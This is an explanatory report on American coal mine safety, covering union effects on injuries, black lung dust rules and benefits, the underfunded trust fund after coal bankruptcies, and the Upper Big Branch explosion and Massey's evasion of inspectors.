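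The commission that hears owners' appeals has also shrunk. In May 2026 it closed its Pittsburgh office and dismissed one commissioner and at least a dozen staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mine Safety Review Commissioner Cut Alongside Pittsburgh Staff* (2026). The advocacy report *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026) contrasts such cuts with more than $1 billion in federal support for the coal industry.

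Inspectors keep the same basic powers, but some of the rules they enforce have changed. In November 2026 MSHA issued five final rules that remove older requirements. EHS Today's *5 Final Rules Issued for Mine Safety* (2026) reports MSHA's position that these requirements no longer apply to any mine and that miners lose no protection. The same month the agency proposed a more contested change, rewriting its limits on silica dust.

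The death figures cannot yet show whether the loss of staff has made coal mines more dangerous. When about ten deaths a year are normal, chance alone can produce anything from four to sixteen, so even a substantial increase in risk could take several years to detect.

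## Strikes, unions and mine safety

Aldrich counted more than 50,000 American building and coal strikes in the late nineteenth century, of which only eleven were directly about safety. Coal miners also struck at least six times against safety measures, five times to oppose a new safety lamp and once for permission to smoke underground at lunch. But in 1969 about 40,000 West Virginia miners stopped work to get compensation for black lung. Studies of the early twentieth century and of the years since 1993 have also found fewer deaths where miners had a union.

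### What strike counts leave out

A list of strikes by cause can hide disputes about danger. If miners paid by the ton struck for pay for the time they spent setting roof props, the record would probably have listed wages as the cause. Workers can also demand more money because a job is dangerous. In *The Elusive Union Safety Effect*, a review of earlier research, Morantz reports that American union members seem to get more extra pay for risky work than nonunion workers do.

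Miners also sought safer mines by means other than strikes. They lobbied for the state mining laws, and three of the eleven demands in the United Mine Workers' first constitution, adopted in 1890, concerned safety and health (Morantz 2013, *Coal Mine Safety*).

Miners who feared for their lives could still have had reason to oppose a safety measure that slowed their work. In a study of how fast miners worked, Boal estimated that slowing down enough to prevent one death would have cost them about $400,000 in 1921 dollars, probably more than they thought the added safety was worth. A miner could therefore want the owner to improve the ventilation and still reject a lamp that slowed him down. Boal also found that the union reduced deaths with little effect on the pace of work, so it must have made mines safer mostly in other ways.

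These points make the count of eleven less surprising, but they do not show that it is wrong. Thousands of the strikes were for better pay, and miners clearly did not usually strike over safety. But the count is a poor measure of how much a single strike could achieve, because a walkout by 40,000 men would add only one to the total.

### The West Virginia strike of 1969

Until 1969 a West Virginia miner with black lung had almost no chance of compensation. I. E. Buff, a heart specialist in Charleston, told the governor in 1968 that only four miners in the state had ever received compensation for the disease, according to Monthly Review's *Rank-and-File Rebellions in the Coalfields, 1964-80*.

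A few local union activists began holding meetings about black lung that autumn. One of them, Joe Malay, told Southern Exposure (1984) that he wrote to about 20 union locals and got one to come. Ten or twelve people attended. In December the activists formed the Black Lung Association to campaign for a state law. They feared the companies would fire them, and they needed several thousand dollars for a lawyer to draft a bill. The association's first president, Charles Brooks, put up his house to help raise the money, and some locals gave $1,000 each.

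Buff and two other doctors, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, spoke at rallies across the coalfields. They brought a dead miner's lungs, and Buff shouted at the audience to feel them. The miners needed doctors on their side because most of the profession was against them. Physicians had long told miners that their "miners' asthma" was harmless, and the provost of health sciences at West Virginia University said that smoking was perhaps the most important cause.

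The national union gave little help. Miners had asked for a compensation campaign at its conventions since 1942, but e-WV's *Black Lung Movement* reports that the leaders ignored or sidetracked these requests until 1968, when the union's president, Tony Boyle, agreed to support a campaign at state level only. According to Williams's *Black Lung Revolt in West Virginia*, the union then joined the state labour federation in proposing a bill that the miners considered much weaker than their own. Malay remembered district officials calling the activists communists.

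On 18 February 1969, while the miners' bill was stuck in committee, men walked out of at least nine mines in two counties (*9 Mines Are Idled Over "Black Lung"*, Beckley Post-Herald, 19 February 1969). Malay recalled that the first group had struck over some other grievance and may have said it was about black lung to avoid being fired. If he was right, the stated cause of this strike was partly an excuse, and the recorded causes of nineteenth-century strikes may be no more reliable.

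Miners drove from county to county asking others to join. By 26 February about 30,000 were on strike, and about 1,000 people marched on the state Capitol (Peeks, 1969, *Coal Miners Sound Call Of "No Law, No Work"*). Governor Arch Moore promised that if the current session failed to pass a law, black lung legislation would come first in July. The miners shouted that they wanted it now. By 5 March, 40,000 of the state's 43,000 miners were on strike, all of them illegally, Monthly Review reports.

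A House committee had produced a weak bill. The full House added several of the miners' demands and passed it 94 to 1. The Senate passed a weaker version, and on 8 March both houses agreed on a bill close to the House's. According to Clio, the miners stayed on strike until Moore signed it on 11 March and returned to work the next morning.

The law made black lung eligible for compensation of up to about $45 to $50 a week. It presumed that a man had contracted the disease if he had worked in a mine for at least two of the previous ten years. The Black Lung Association said the law fell short in seven ways, and one legislator later called it "an awfully watered-down compromise". The law helped men who were already ill but did not require owners to reduce the dust.

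Congress limited coal dust in mines that December. The strike helped make black lung a national issue, but it came three months after the Farmington explosion, and nobody can say what Congress would have done after either event alone. The strike also encouraged opposition to Boyle within the union. Joseph Yablonski ran against him that year and was murdered along with his wife and daughter. Arnold Miller, an organiser for the Black Lung Association, later became the union's president.

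### What a union does inside a mine

A miner who investigates a hazard spends his own time and may anger his employer, while everyone who works near him shares the benefit. Each miner therefore has a reason to leave the investigating to someone else. A union can spread the work and the risk among its members and speak for them, so no one has to complain alone.

The United Mine Workers has a health and safety committee at each mine. Its members carry out their own inspections, train other miners and follow the owner's appeals against penalties. They also accompany federal inspectors, because an experienced miner can point out dangers that a visitor would miss. The union's contract with the coal operators allows the committee to close a dangerous section in extreme cases.

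Federal law protects non-union miners too. The 1977 Mine Act forbids mine owners to punish miners for reporting hazards, and the commission that hears mine safety cases has extended this protection to miners who refuse work they reasonably believe is dangerous. But a miner who refuses alone has to trust that he will win his case if the owner fires him. When a committee closes a section, no miner has to take that risk alone. Union members can still fear dismissal, as the men who met in 1968 did, partly because they could not count on their union's officials to defend them.

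Unions can also affect what an owner pays for accidents. Experience rating works only if insurers hear about injuries, and Morantz argues that unions help by encouraging members to report them.

### Deaths and injuries at union mines, 1993 to 2010

A union's effect on safety is hard to measure because union mines report injuries more fully, so they can record more injuries than non-union mines even if fewer people get hurt. Morantz therefore compared injuries that are easy to leave unreported with injuries that are hard to hide. Her 2013 study covers 2,645 underground soft-coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. It combines MSHA's accident reports with Energy Department records of which mines had a union.

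Her model can be written in simplified form as

expected injuries = hours worked × base rate × R × other factors

R is the factor for a mine's union status. It is 1 for a non-union mine, and for a union mine it is the number that best fits the data. The other factors include the mine's size, age, productivity, district and recent record of injuries and penalties. For traumatic injuries, which include fractures, burns, cuts, amputations and deaths, R was 0.765, so a union mine would have about 31 of them where a similar non-union mine had 40. Other injuries, such as those caused by repeated movements, are easier to dispute or ignore.

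The second column of results below adds confidential data on the coal seams and mining methods, which were available only from 1998.

| Type of injury | Union mines compared with non-union mines, 1993–2010 | With the added data, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer | 58% fewer |
| All traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | 31% fewer |
| All injuries | 15% more | 4% more, possibly by chance |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more | 26% more |

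If non-union mines leave many minor injuries out of their reports, union mines should look best on deaths and worst on non-traumatic injuries, and the results follow that order. It is hard to think of another reason why union mines would report fewer broken bones but more strains, so fuller reporting is probably a large part of the explanation.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Morantz puts the reduction at 14 to 32 per cent for traumatic injuries and 29 to 83 per cent for deaths. The range for deaths is wide because only 75 miners died in union mines over the 18 years, compared with 278 in non-union mines.

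The benefit was also concentrated in large mines. Among the largest quarter of mines, unionized mines had 30 per cent fewer traumatic injuries and 69 per cent fewer deaths. Among the smaller half, Morantz found no clear reduction in traumatic injuries. She suggests that a small mine may have too few union members to run an active safety committee.

### Were the union mines safer to begin with?

Most researchers expect unions to form at the more dangerous mines, since dangerous work gives people a reason to join. If so, comparing deaths at union and nonunion mines would understate the union's effect. But owners who spend little on safety might also be good at keeping unions out. Union mines would then have been safer before the union arrived, and the comparison would overstate its effect. Morantz considers this plausible, though she knows of no research that confirms it.

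Union and non-union miners may also have differed. In 2010 the median union miner was 51, while the median non-union miner was about 45. Morantz had no data on age or experience at individual mines. She argues that age is unlikely to explain much, because the gap in traumatic injuries widened sharply in the 1990s while the difference in the share of young miners hardly changed.

Morantz followed 164 mines that gained or lost a union, which removes the effect of permanent differences between mines. Deaths were 62 per cent lower in the years when a mine had a union. Traumatic injuries were 10 per cent lower, which could be chance, and with the confidential data they were 4 per cent higher. She gives these results little weight because more than half of the mines went through some other upheaval at about the time their union status changed, such as a new owner or a drop of more than half in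 production. Her caution is fair, but it leaves the result for traumatic injuries dependent on comparisons between different mines.

The timing of the safety gap raises another doubt. From 1993 to 1998 traumatic injuries were only 8 per cent lower at union mines, a difference that could be due to chance. They were 33 per cent lower in the next six years and 31 per cent lower in the six after that. Morantz thinks the union needed time to train its safety committees. It put more money and attention into this training after Richard Trumka became president in 1982. But the number of union mines in her data fell from 294 in the first period to 65 in the last. If the best-run union mines were the most likely to survive, the gap could have widened without the committees getting any better.

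### Why earlier studies disagree

Studies of the period before the New Deal disagree about whether unionization made coal mines safer. *The Effect of Unionism on Accidents in U.S. Coal Mining, 1897-1929* (Boal 2009) used records from states and individual mines. According to Morantz, it found that the union reduced deaths by at least 20 per cent, after allowing for state safety laws. Two studies by Fishback, using other data from the early twentieth century, found no significant effect on accidents.

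Research on the 1970s and 1980s found no safety benefit from unions, and several studies found more injuries at union mines. Appleton and Baker, for example, compared 213 mines in Kentucky and Virginia in 1978 and found that even serious injuries were more common at union mines. They suggested that union rules on bidding for jobs might be putting men into work they had not done before, or that union miners were less motivated.

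Inconsistent injury reporting explains some of these results. The National Research Council found in 1982 that union mines no longer looked worse than nonunion mines, but did not look better either, once it left out the types of injury that mines reported least consistently. Union mines had fewer deaths, but that difference disappeared when the council accounted for mine size.

Morantz applied a method like Appleton and Baker's to her own data and still found a benefit from unions, so their method alone probably does not explain why they found none. The union may have done little for safety in the 1970s. Miners and owners were in constant conflict, with 414 strikes at soft-coal mines in 1978 alone, and a safety committee has more trouble getting hazards fixed when the two sides barely cooperate.

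### Unions and federal inspectors

A union might also make a mine safer by getting inspectors to enforce the law more strictly. David Weil found signs of this in the early 1980s. Inspectors visited union mines more often, stayed longer and gave owners less time to correct violations. Those owners also paid higher penalties and had less success in getting them reduced.

Morantz (2011), in *Does Unionization Strengthen Regulatory Enforcement?*, looked for the same differences in underground mines from 1995 to 2009. Some had disappeared. Inspectors found about as many violations at union mines as at similar non-union ones and allowed about as much time to correct them. But they still spent longer on regular inspections of small union mines. In her main estimate, the difference is 24 hours a quarter at the smallest mines and shrinks to zero at mines with about 115 full-time workers.

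Total fines were also higher at small union mines, by up to about a quarter. This was partly because MSHA's formula raises fines in steps as mines get larger, and those steps happened to add more to the fines of union mines. An ordinary fine averaged only $623, so an increase of a quarter is unlikely to have made owners much more careful.

Stricter enforcement cannot explain most of the difference in deaths and injuries between union and non-union mines, because inspectors gave extra attention to small union mines, while the union's apparent benefit was greatest in large ones. The union safety committees' own inspections and their power to close a section of a mine are more likely explanations. Morantz could not test them, because her data showed which mines had a union but not how active its committee was.

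## Black lung: dust limits and who paid for the disease

In 1969 Congress limited the dust in American coal mines and created benefits for miners already disabled by black lung. By the late 1990s the share of long-serving miners with the disease had fallen from about 30 per cent to 5 per cent. It has since risen again, and Perkins and colleagues report that 32.5 per cent of long-serving miners in Central Appalachia now have it. Mine owners are supposed to pay the benefits of miners disabled by the disease, but three owners that filed for bankruptcy between 2014 and 2016 left a federal fund to pay an estimated $865 million.

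### Why miners could not simply sue

The finest coal and rock dust reaches deep into the lungs, which form scar tissue around it. In *As black lung surges in Appalachia, Trump administration halts enforcement* (Frazier, 2026), the journalist Howard Berkes says that the lungs cannot expel silica, a mineral in the rock around coal seams, so they keep adding scar tissue. In the severe form, progressive massive fibrosis, the scars grow together into large masses. The disease usually takes ten years or more to show on an X-ray and can get worse after a miner leaves the industry.

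Suppose a miner spends eight years at each of three mines and falls ill ten years after leaving the last one. To win a lawsuit, he has to show how much dust he breathed decades ago and which owner's dust made him ill. He also has to rebut a doctor who blames cigarettes. Even proving that he worked at a mine can be hard once it has closed. According to KNAU's *Coal miners face barriers to accessing federal black lung benefits, watchdog says* (2026), Alex Osif, who helps former miners on the Navajo Nation claim benefits, has this trouble with mines that closed about ten years ago and left nothing behind.

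Workers' compensation did not fill the gap, because the states had designed it for accidents. Miners could not rely on higher wages for dangerous work either, because workers can bargain only over dangers they know about. John Robinson, a Virginia miner, once thought the pay was worth the toll on his body, but doctors diagnosed him with black lung at 47 and he no longer thinks so (Myers, 2026, *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*).

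### What doctors told miners before 1969

American doctors had noticed since the 1830s that coal miners coughed up black sputum and struggled to breathe, but in the early twentieth century public health officials and mine owners still dismissed concerns about dust. In many coal towns the company chose the doctor and deducted his fee from the miners' wages, so a doctor who blamed the dust was blaming the company that had hired him.

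The delay in recognizing black lung was partly an honest mistake. Researchers knew that silica scarred the lungs of men who drilled hard rock, and many concluded that coal dust low in silica was only a nuisance. But British researchers studied miners in South Wales and found that coal dust was dangerous too, and Britain began compensating coal miners for the disease in 1943. American officials could have read the same research, so ignorance does not explain why Congress waited another 26 years to act.

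### The dust limit and who measured the dust

The 1969 Act limited fine dust to 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air from 1970 and to 2 milligrams from the end of 1972. MSHA issued a rule in 2014 that lowered the limit to 1.5 milligrams from August 2016. Silica had no separate limit in coal mines. Instead, when more than 5 per cent of the dust was quartz, the commonest form of silica, a formula reduced the original 2-milligram limit:

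dust limit in milligrams = 10 ÷ percentage of quartz

The dust limit was 1 milligram per cubic metre if a tenth of the dust was quartz, and half a milligram if a fifth was. Either way, the air miners breathed could contain up to 0.1 milligrams (100 micrograms) of quartz per cubic metre.

Mine owners took most of the dust samples themselves. A miner wore a small pump that drew air through a filter, and the company sent the filter to the government. Companies could easily get a low reading without cheating, because a sample counted even if the miners were producing only half their usual amount of coal, and sampling stopped after eight hours even if the shift lasted ten. The 2014 rule required production to be at least 80 per cent of normal, extended sampling to the whole shift, and introduced a monitor that displays the dust level as the miner works.

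Some companies tampered with their dust samples. In 1991 Peabody Coal pleaded guilty to doing so and paid a $500,000 fine. The same year the Labor Department accused about 500 companies of tampering at more than 800 mines and proposed about $5 million in fines. Its main evidence was filters with pale centres, as if someone had blown the dust off. The companies replied that rough handling could leave the same mark. The department lost a test case, and in 1998 a federal appeals court agreed that it had not proved deliberate tampering.

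The accusations continued after the newer equipment arrived. In 2018 a federal grand jury charged eight former managers and safety officials of Armstrong Coal with conspiring to falsify dust tests at two Kentucky mines. Prosecutors alleged that some samplers had run in clean air. Armstrong's parent company had filed for bankruptcy the year before.

These cases cannot show how common cheating was, because successful cheating produces samples that look normal. Black lung among long-serving miners fell by about five sixths while owners were taking most of the samples, so the limit was still useful despite the cheating.

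### The return of severe disease

The 1969 Act also set up a programme to X-ray working miners. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, runs it. About 0.3 per cent of long-serving miners in Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia had progressive massive fibrosis in the late 1990s, and 3.2 per cent had it by 2012. In 2016 Brandon Crum, a radiologist in eastern Kentucky, alerted NIOSH to the cases he was seeing, and the agency confirmed 60 from a 20-month period at his practice.

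Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of the federal workplace safety agency, writes in *MSHA Silica Proposal* (2026) that one in 20 coal miners in Central Appalachia now has the severe form of black lung, including men in their thirties and forties. He also cites an earlier federal estimate that about a fifth of the region's miners had some form of the disease. The 32.5 per cent figure comes from a NIOSH study published in August 2026. Perkins and colleagues report that it is more than 60 per cent higher than the rate in NIOSH's 2018 study and that rates are now the highest since 1978.

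The 5 per cent figure is national and the 32.5 per cent figure covers the worst-affected region, so together they don't show a rise from one to the other. Miners also choose whether to be X-rayed, and those who feel ill might be keener to come, or might stay away because they fear losing their jobs. But only a very large change in who came could produce a tenfold rise in severe disease, and Crum found his cases outside the screening programme.

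The main explanation for the increase is silica dust from rock. Companies mined the thick seams of Central Appalachia first, and miners there now cut through several feet of rock to reach seams as thin as 20 inches. Miners told researchers the work was like "sitting in a cloud". Barab says silica is 20 times as toxic as coal dust. Perkins and colleagues also list longer hours, smaller mines and bad sampling among the causes, so silica may not account for the whole increase.

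The dust standard in force from 2016 allowed mines to expose workers to more silica than the limit MSHA adopted in 2024. Air with 1.5 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, 5 per cent of it quartz (a form of silica), met the 2016 standard but contained 75 micrograms of quartz per cubic metre, which is above the 2024 limit.

### The 2024 silica rule

In April 2024 MSHA limited silica to 50 micrograms per cubic metre in all mines, half of what the old formula allowed. It also set an "action level" of 25 micrograms, above which owners have to take further steps such as regular sampling. The government expected the rule to prevent about 1,000 deaths and nearly 4,000 cases of disease, and to cost the coal industry $8.2 million a year, or about $130 per coal miner.

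MSHA was due to begin enforcing the rule in coal mines in April 2025, but postponed enforcement by four months and then by another two. Industry groups had challenged the rule, and the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended its deadlines. In December 2025 the government announced that it would reconsider the rule, and in April 2026 MSHA said it was not enforcing the rule because of the court's order. The older standards still apply. In August, Northey and Bogardus (2026) reported in *White House completes review of black lung dust rule* that the White House had finished reviewing a replacement rule.

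MSHA proposed that replacement on 10 November 2026. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026), it keeps the limit of 50 micrograms but changes the requirements for sampling, medical checks, record-keeping and respirators. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and MSHA plans a hearing. The agency says the changes will better protect miners. Groups that campaign against black lung called the proposal an "earlier death sentence", according to Hicks's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026).

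Barab objects to three of the changes. An owner would break the limit only if a sample exceeded it by more than 21 per cent, a reading of about 60 micrograms. Inspectors could penalise an owner using only samples they had taken themselves. Owners could also rely more on respirators.

The margin is there for a good reason, since no sampler is perfectly accurate. If readings are as likely to be too high as too low, a mine with exactly 50 micrograms in its air would fail half its tests without a margin, but a mine with 60 would pass about half with one. In practice, the margin raises the limit unless owners aim well below the limit.

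The change in who takes the samples could do more harm, because an owner could then run a dusty mine between MSHA's quarterly inspections without risking a penalty for exceeding the limit. It would, however, remove one reason for owners to falsify their own samples, which matters given the industry's record.

The government also nearly ended the lung screening that revealed the problem. In April 2025 it laid off much of NIOSH's staff, including the people who ran the X-ray programme. A miner sued, and in May a federal judge in West Virginia ordered the government to restore the programme. The study NIOSH published in August 2026 includes data up to 2025, so the agency could still track the disease.

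### Evidence that owners kept back

A miner totally disabled by black lung can claim federal benefits: medical care and a monthly payment, which is $793 for a miner without dependants. The miner's former employer can contest the claim, and can usually afford more doctors than the miner can.

Gary Fox, a West Virginia miner, applied for black lung benefits in 1999 after a surgeon had removed a mass from his lung. A hospital pathologist had not diagnosed black lung. Lawyers for his employer, Elk Run Coal, sent the tissue to two more pathologists, whose reports supported Fox's claim. The lawyers kept these reports from Fox, the judge and the company's other medical experts. Fox had no lawyer and lost in 2001. He went back to work underground for about five years.

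When Fox applied again, a new lawyer forced the company to hand over the reports, and it agreed to pay. Fox died in 2009. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company's conduct was not fraud on the court, so his widow could not recover the benefits he had lost under the first decision. Two years later the Labor Department began requiring both sides to share all the medical evidence they obtain for a claim.

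Owners also benefited from doctors who rarely accepted that a miner had the disease. In 2013 the journalist Chris Hamby examined more than 1,500 claims in which Paul Wheeler, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins, had read X-rays, mostly for coal companies. Wheeler had not found severe black lung in any of them. Other doctors had found it in many of the same miners, and biopsies or autopsies had sometimes proved those doctors right.

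In its May 2026 report *Black Lung Benefits Program*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 7,709 miners receiving benefits in 2024. Claims are still slow. Some miners had waited years for a decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department to Increase Scrutiny of Black Lung Benefits* (2026), and some who won then had trouble getting the company to pay for treatment. The Labor Department does not check whether companies provide this medical cover.

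### The last employer and the coal tax

When a miner has worked for several employers, federal law generally requires the most recent one to pay the whole benefit, provided that it employed him for at least a year and can afford to pay, according to the Department of Labor's *Black Lung Benefits Act* (2024). The miner therefore does not have to prove whose dust made him ill. However, the owner of a cleaner mine where he spent his last two years may have to pay the whole benefit, even if an earlier owner exposed him to heavy dust for twenty years.

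If no such employer exists or it cannot pay, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays instead. Congress created the fund in the late 1970s and financed it with a tax on coal, so that the industry rather than the public would bear the cost. Since 1986 the tax has mostly been $1.10 a ton for coal from underground mines and 55 cents a ton for coal from surface mines, capped at 4.4 per cent of the price. The rates fell by more than half in 2019 and returned to their earlier level in 2020. Congress made the restored rates permanent in 2022.

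The tax makes coal companies pay for black lung as a group, but it doesn't reward a company for controlling dust. An underground mine that sells a million tons owes up to $1.1 million no matter how dusty its air is. The tax also exempts exports, although foreign steelmakers buy much of the coal from Central Appalachia, where the disease is worst.

The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund has never raised enough money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019), and Congress has at times forgiven or refinanced its debt. The fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, and by 2018 it owed more than $4 billion. In the 2019 fiscal year it borrowed about $1.9 billion, most of which probably went to repaying earlier loans, because benefits cost far less. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2026) estimates that in 2025 the fund took in $281 million and paid $185 million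 in benefits. On those figures, its income would cover benefits if it did not have to service its old debt.

### How Alpha Natural Resources ran out of money first

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it. Black lung makes this especially likely, because a coal company can sell the coal and pay out the profits years before the miners who dug it fall ill. The law tries to prevent this by requiring owners to buy insurance or get permission to self-insure. A company that self-insures pays claims as they arise and deposits collateral with the Labor Department in case the company fails.

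The department used to set this collateral according to the company's size. A company worth at least $1 billion had to deposit three years' worth of its current benefit payments, while one worth less than $500 million had to deposit ten years' worth. The largest companies, which could leave the biggest unpaid bills, therefore had to deposit the least for each dollar of current payments. The department did not estimate how many of a company's other miners would fall ill later.

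When Alpha Natural Resources, one of the country's largest coal companies, filed for bankruptcy in 2015, it had deposited about $12 million as collateral for its black lung obligations. GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2020) reports the Labor Department's estimate that $494 million of those obligations, more than 40 times the deposit, would pass to the trust fund. The estimate covered 1,839 people, including some whose claims the department expected to approve only in later years.

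| Company | Collateral | Benefits passed to the fund | People affected | Collateral as a share of those benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | $12 million | $494 million | 1,839 | 2.4% |
| Patriot Coal | $15 million | $230 million | 993 | 6.5% |
| James River Coal | $0.4 million | $141 million | 490 | 0.3% |

Benefits for Alpha's miners and their survivors come to about $269,000 each. Suppose that an owner could prevent one case costing that much twenty years from now by spending money on water sprays and ventilation today. At 5 per cent interest, the future bill is equivalent to about $101,000 now, so an owner who was certain to pay it would spend up to that amount. If he instead expects a one-in-two chance of bankruptcy by then, and has deposited 2.4 per cent of the bill, his expected cost is

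$101,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.024) = about $52,000

He would therefore reject an $80,000 improvement that was worth making. If he had to provide security for the whole bill, he would expect to pay the full $101,000 and would make the improvement. The real gap is larger, because the benefits do not cover everything a miner loses when he can no longer breathe properly.

GAO's figures cover who paid for the disease but don't measure how much dust Alpha's miners breathed. They are also not evidence that Alpha planned its bankruptcy to escape these bills, and officials told GAO that companies rarely stop paying benefits until they file. But managers can gain from weak security without planning a bankruptcy, because they can keep what they earned before it. Representative Bobby Scott, who chaired the House committee that examined the bankruptcies, complained that executives had taken tens of millions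 of dollars in pay and bonuses while nearly $1 billion in costs moved to taxpayers (Appalachian Citizens' Law Center, 2020).

The Labor Department had seen some of the danger and failed to act. In 2001 it asked James River for another $5 million. The company never provided it, but the department let it continue to self-insure until it went bankrupt thirteen years later. In August 2014 the department demanded $65 million more from Patriot. Patriot appealed, and the appeal was still undecided when it filed for bankruptcy the following May. In 2015 officials recommended ending Murray Energy's right to self-insure. Murray also appealed, and had not received a decision when it went bankrupt in 2019.

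Some coal companies went bankrupt without passing their obligations to the fund. Among the eight bankruptcies GAO examined from 2014 to 2016, three other self-insured companies, Arch Coal, Peabody Energy and Walter Energy, passed their obligations to a buyer or a reorganised company. The remaining two companies had commercial insurance and left nothing to the fund, because the law requires an insurer to keep paying after its customer fails. Two companies are a small sample, but the legal duty is a good reason to expect the same result elsewhere, as long as the insurer stays solvent.

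### Making owners cover the whole bill

In 2019 the Labor Department began estimating each company's future claims and setting the company's collateral according to its risk of failing. At first a low-risk company had to post collateral for only 15 per cent of its expected obligations. The department later planned to raise that to 70 per cent, and to require 85 per cent from medium-risk companies and 100 per cent from high-risk ones. It then found that its financial measures did not consistently predict which companies would get into financial trouble.

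In 2023 the Department of Labor proposed a simpler rule under which every self-insured company would provide security for 120 per cent of its expected obligations. Coal companies objected that this would cost too much and that they had planned their businesses around the old requirements. They did not supply price quotes for the bonds they said they could not afford. The final rule, issued in December 2024, reduced the figure to 100 per cent and gave companies a year to reach it.

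The rule took effect in January 2025, but the department may not have enforced it. Bloomberg Government's *DOL Ignoring Biden’s Black Lung Benefits Rule, Democrats Say* (2025) reports that Scott and another Democrat, Ilhan Omar, asked for proof of enforcement that December after hearing there was none. In July 2026 the department proposed new rules on the amount and form of security that coal companies must provide, and it took comments until 28 September. Scott's statement, House Committee on Education and Workforce Democrats' *Scott Slams Trump Administration Failing to Hold Coal Operators Accountable* (2026), criticises the proposal for returning to a complicated formula that the department had struggled to enforce. Scott is a political opponent of the administration, but the department's own account of its 2019 system supports him on this point. A formula that requires less security from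 financially sound companies protects the fund only if officials can tell which companies are sound, and they had already failed to do this.

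## The Upper Big Branch explosion, fines and disclosure

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, the most in an American coal mine for 40 years. In the 18 months before the explosion, federal inspectors cited the mine for 684 violations and proposed more than $1.3 million in fines, according to MSHA's internal review (2012). The fines did not make Massey fix the mine, and Massey's chief executive later went to prison for conspiring to break safety law. Alpha Natural Resources, another large coal company, bought Massey four years before Alpha went bankrupt and left the black lung fund to pay its miners' benefits.

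### How a small fire became a disaster

Miners at Upper Big Branch cut coal with a shearer, a machine that moves on a track along a wide coal face and has rotating drums fitted with metal bits. When a worn bit hits sandstone, friction leaves a smear of very hot metal on the rock. Water sprays are supposed to cool the smear. On the day of the explosion, two bits were worn flat and seven spray nozzles were missing. MSHA concluded that a hot smear probably lit a small amount of methane shortly before 3 p.m.

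The methane had collected because too little air reached that end of the face. Massey's approved plan required two rows of extra roof supports in the tunnel that carried air away, but the company had installed only one. Part of the roof fell and restricted the airflow. Someone switched off the shearer, probably after seeing the flame, and the miners nearby began to leave. About two minutes later the flame reached a larger pocket of methane, which exploded.

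This first explosion was small, but it ignited coal dust that had built up over weeks and months. The burning dust carried the blast through the mine and killed men as far as 5,000 feet away. Rock dust would have stopped it, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had spread any in the tunnel beside the shearer since mining began on that face.

MSHA rejected the possibility that a massive release of methane, which would have been harder to prevent, had caused the explosion. The path of the flames, the pressures and the amount of gas detected did not fit such a release. *Upper Big Branch* (McAteer, Beall and colleagues, 2011), the report of an independent panel appointed by the state's governor, also blamed poor ventilation, missing rock dust and badly maintained sprays. Sediment had clogged the sprays because the company did not properly filter the water it drew for them from a nearby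 river.

### What Massey hid from inspectors

The law requires mine owners to keep a book, open to inspectors and miners, that records every hazard they find. Massey also kept production and maintenance books for its own use, and some hazards appeared only in those, including the practice of removing sprays from the shearer. Keeping a second set of books is legal, as an MSHA official acknowledged in a briefing reported by Safety+Health, but omitting hazards from the official book is illegal. The company also had twice as many accidents in 2009 as it reported.

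When inspectors arrived, staff on the surface warned the miners underground, who could then fix or hide hazards before the inspectors got there. Managers also changed the airflow in the places inspectors planned to visit. Giving such warnings is illegal. The mine's head of security told investigators that company policy forbade the warnings, although he had ordered guards to give them. In 2011 a jury convicted him of lying.

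Miners seldom spoke up about safety. The mine had no union, and managers threatened people who stopped work over safety concerns. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, Chris Blanchard, the head of the Massey subsidiary that ran the mine, threatened to "get rid of every one of you". MSHA had a phone line for anonymous complaints, but in the four years before the explosion it received none about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch.

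### Why the citations did not work

Inspectors found hundreds of violations despite the concealment, so it does not fully explain the failure. They spent 1,854 hours at the mine in 2009, nearly twice as many as in 2007. The table shows the powers MSHA had and how it used them.

| Power | What it does | Use at Upper Big Branch before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine | Charges the owner for each violation | 684 violations in 18 months, with proposed fines averaging about $1,900 |
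| Closure order for repeated serious violations | Removes miners from the affected area | 48 orders in 2009 |
| Flagrant violation | Allows a fine of up to $220,000 | Never used |
| Investigation of managers | Can lead to penalties for individuals | Not carried out in six cases that warranted it |
| Pattern of violations | Closes the affected area after each further serious violation | Never used |

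The proposed fines came to about $2,400 a day. At $40 an hour, the labour cost used in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, that would pay for seven extra workers on eight-hour shifts. Leaving aside closures and accidents, Massey saved money by breaking the law if obeying it took more than seven extra workers a day. Alpha paid the equivalent of $8.5 billion for Massey, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *$209 Million Settlement in Upper Big Branch Case* (2011), and the $1.3 million in proposed fines was less than 0.02 per cent of that.

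A senior safety official at Massey warned the chief executive, Don Blankenship, that the attitude at many of the company's mines was "if you can get the footage, we can pay the fines". Blanchard told a grand jury that Blankenship had called it "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines". Both statements appear in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017). But Blanchard testified at the trial that he had not conspired with Blankenship, and that prosecutors had threatened to charge him if he did not appear before the grand jury. The day after the explosion, Blankenship said publicly that violations were "unfortunately a normal part of the mining process", according to *Mine Safety Penalty Structure and Enforcement Mechanisms of the Mine Act* (2014).

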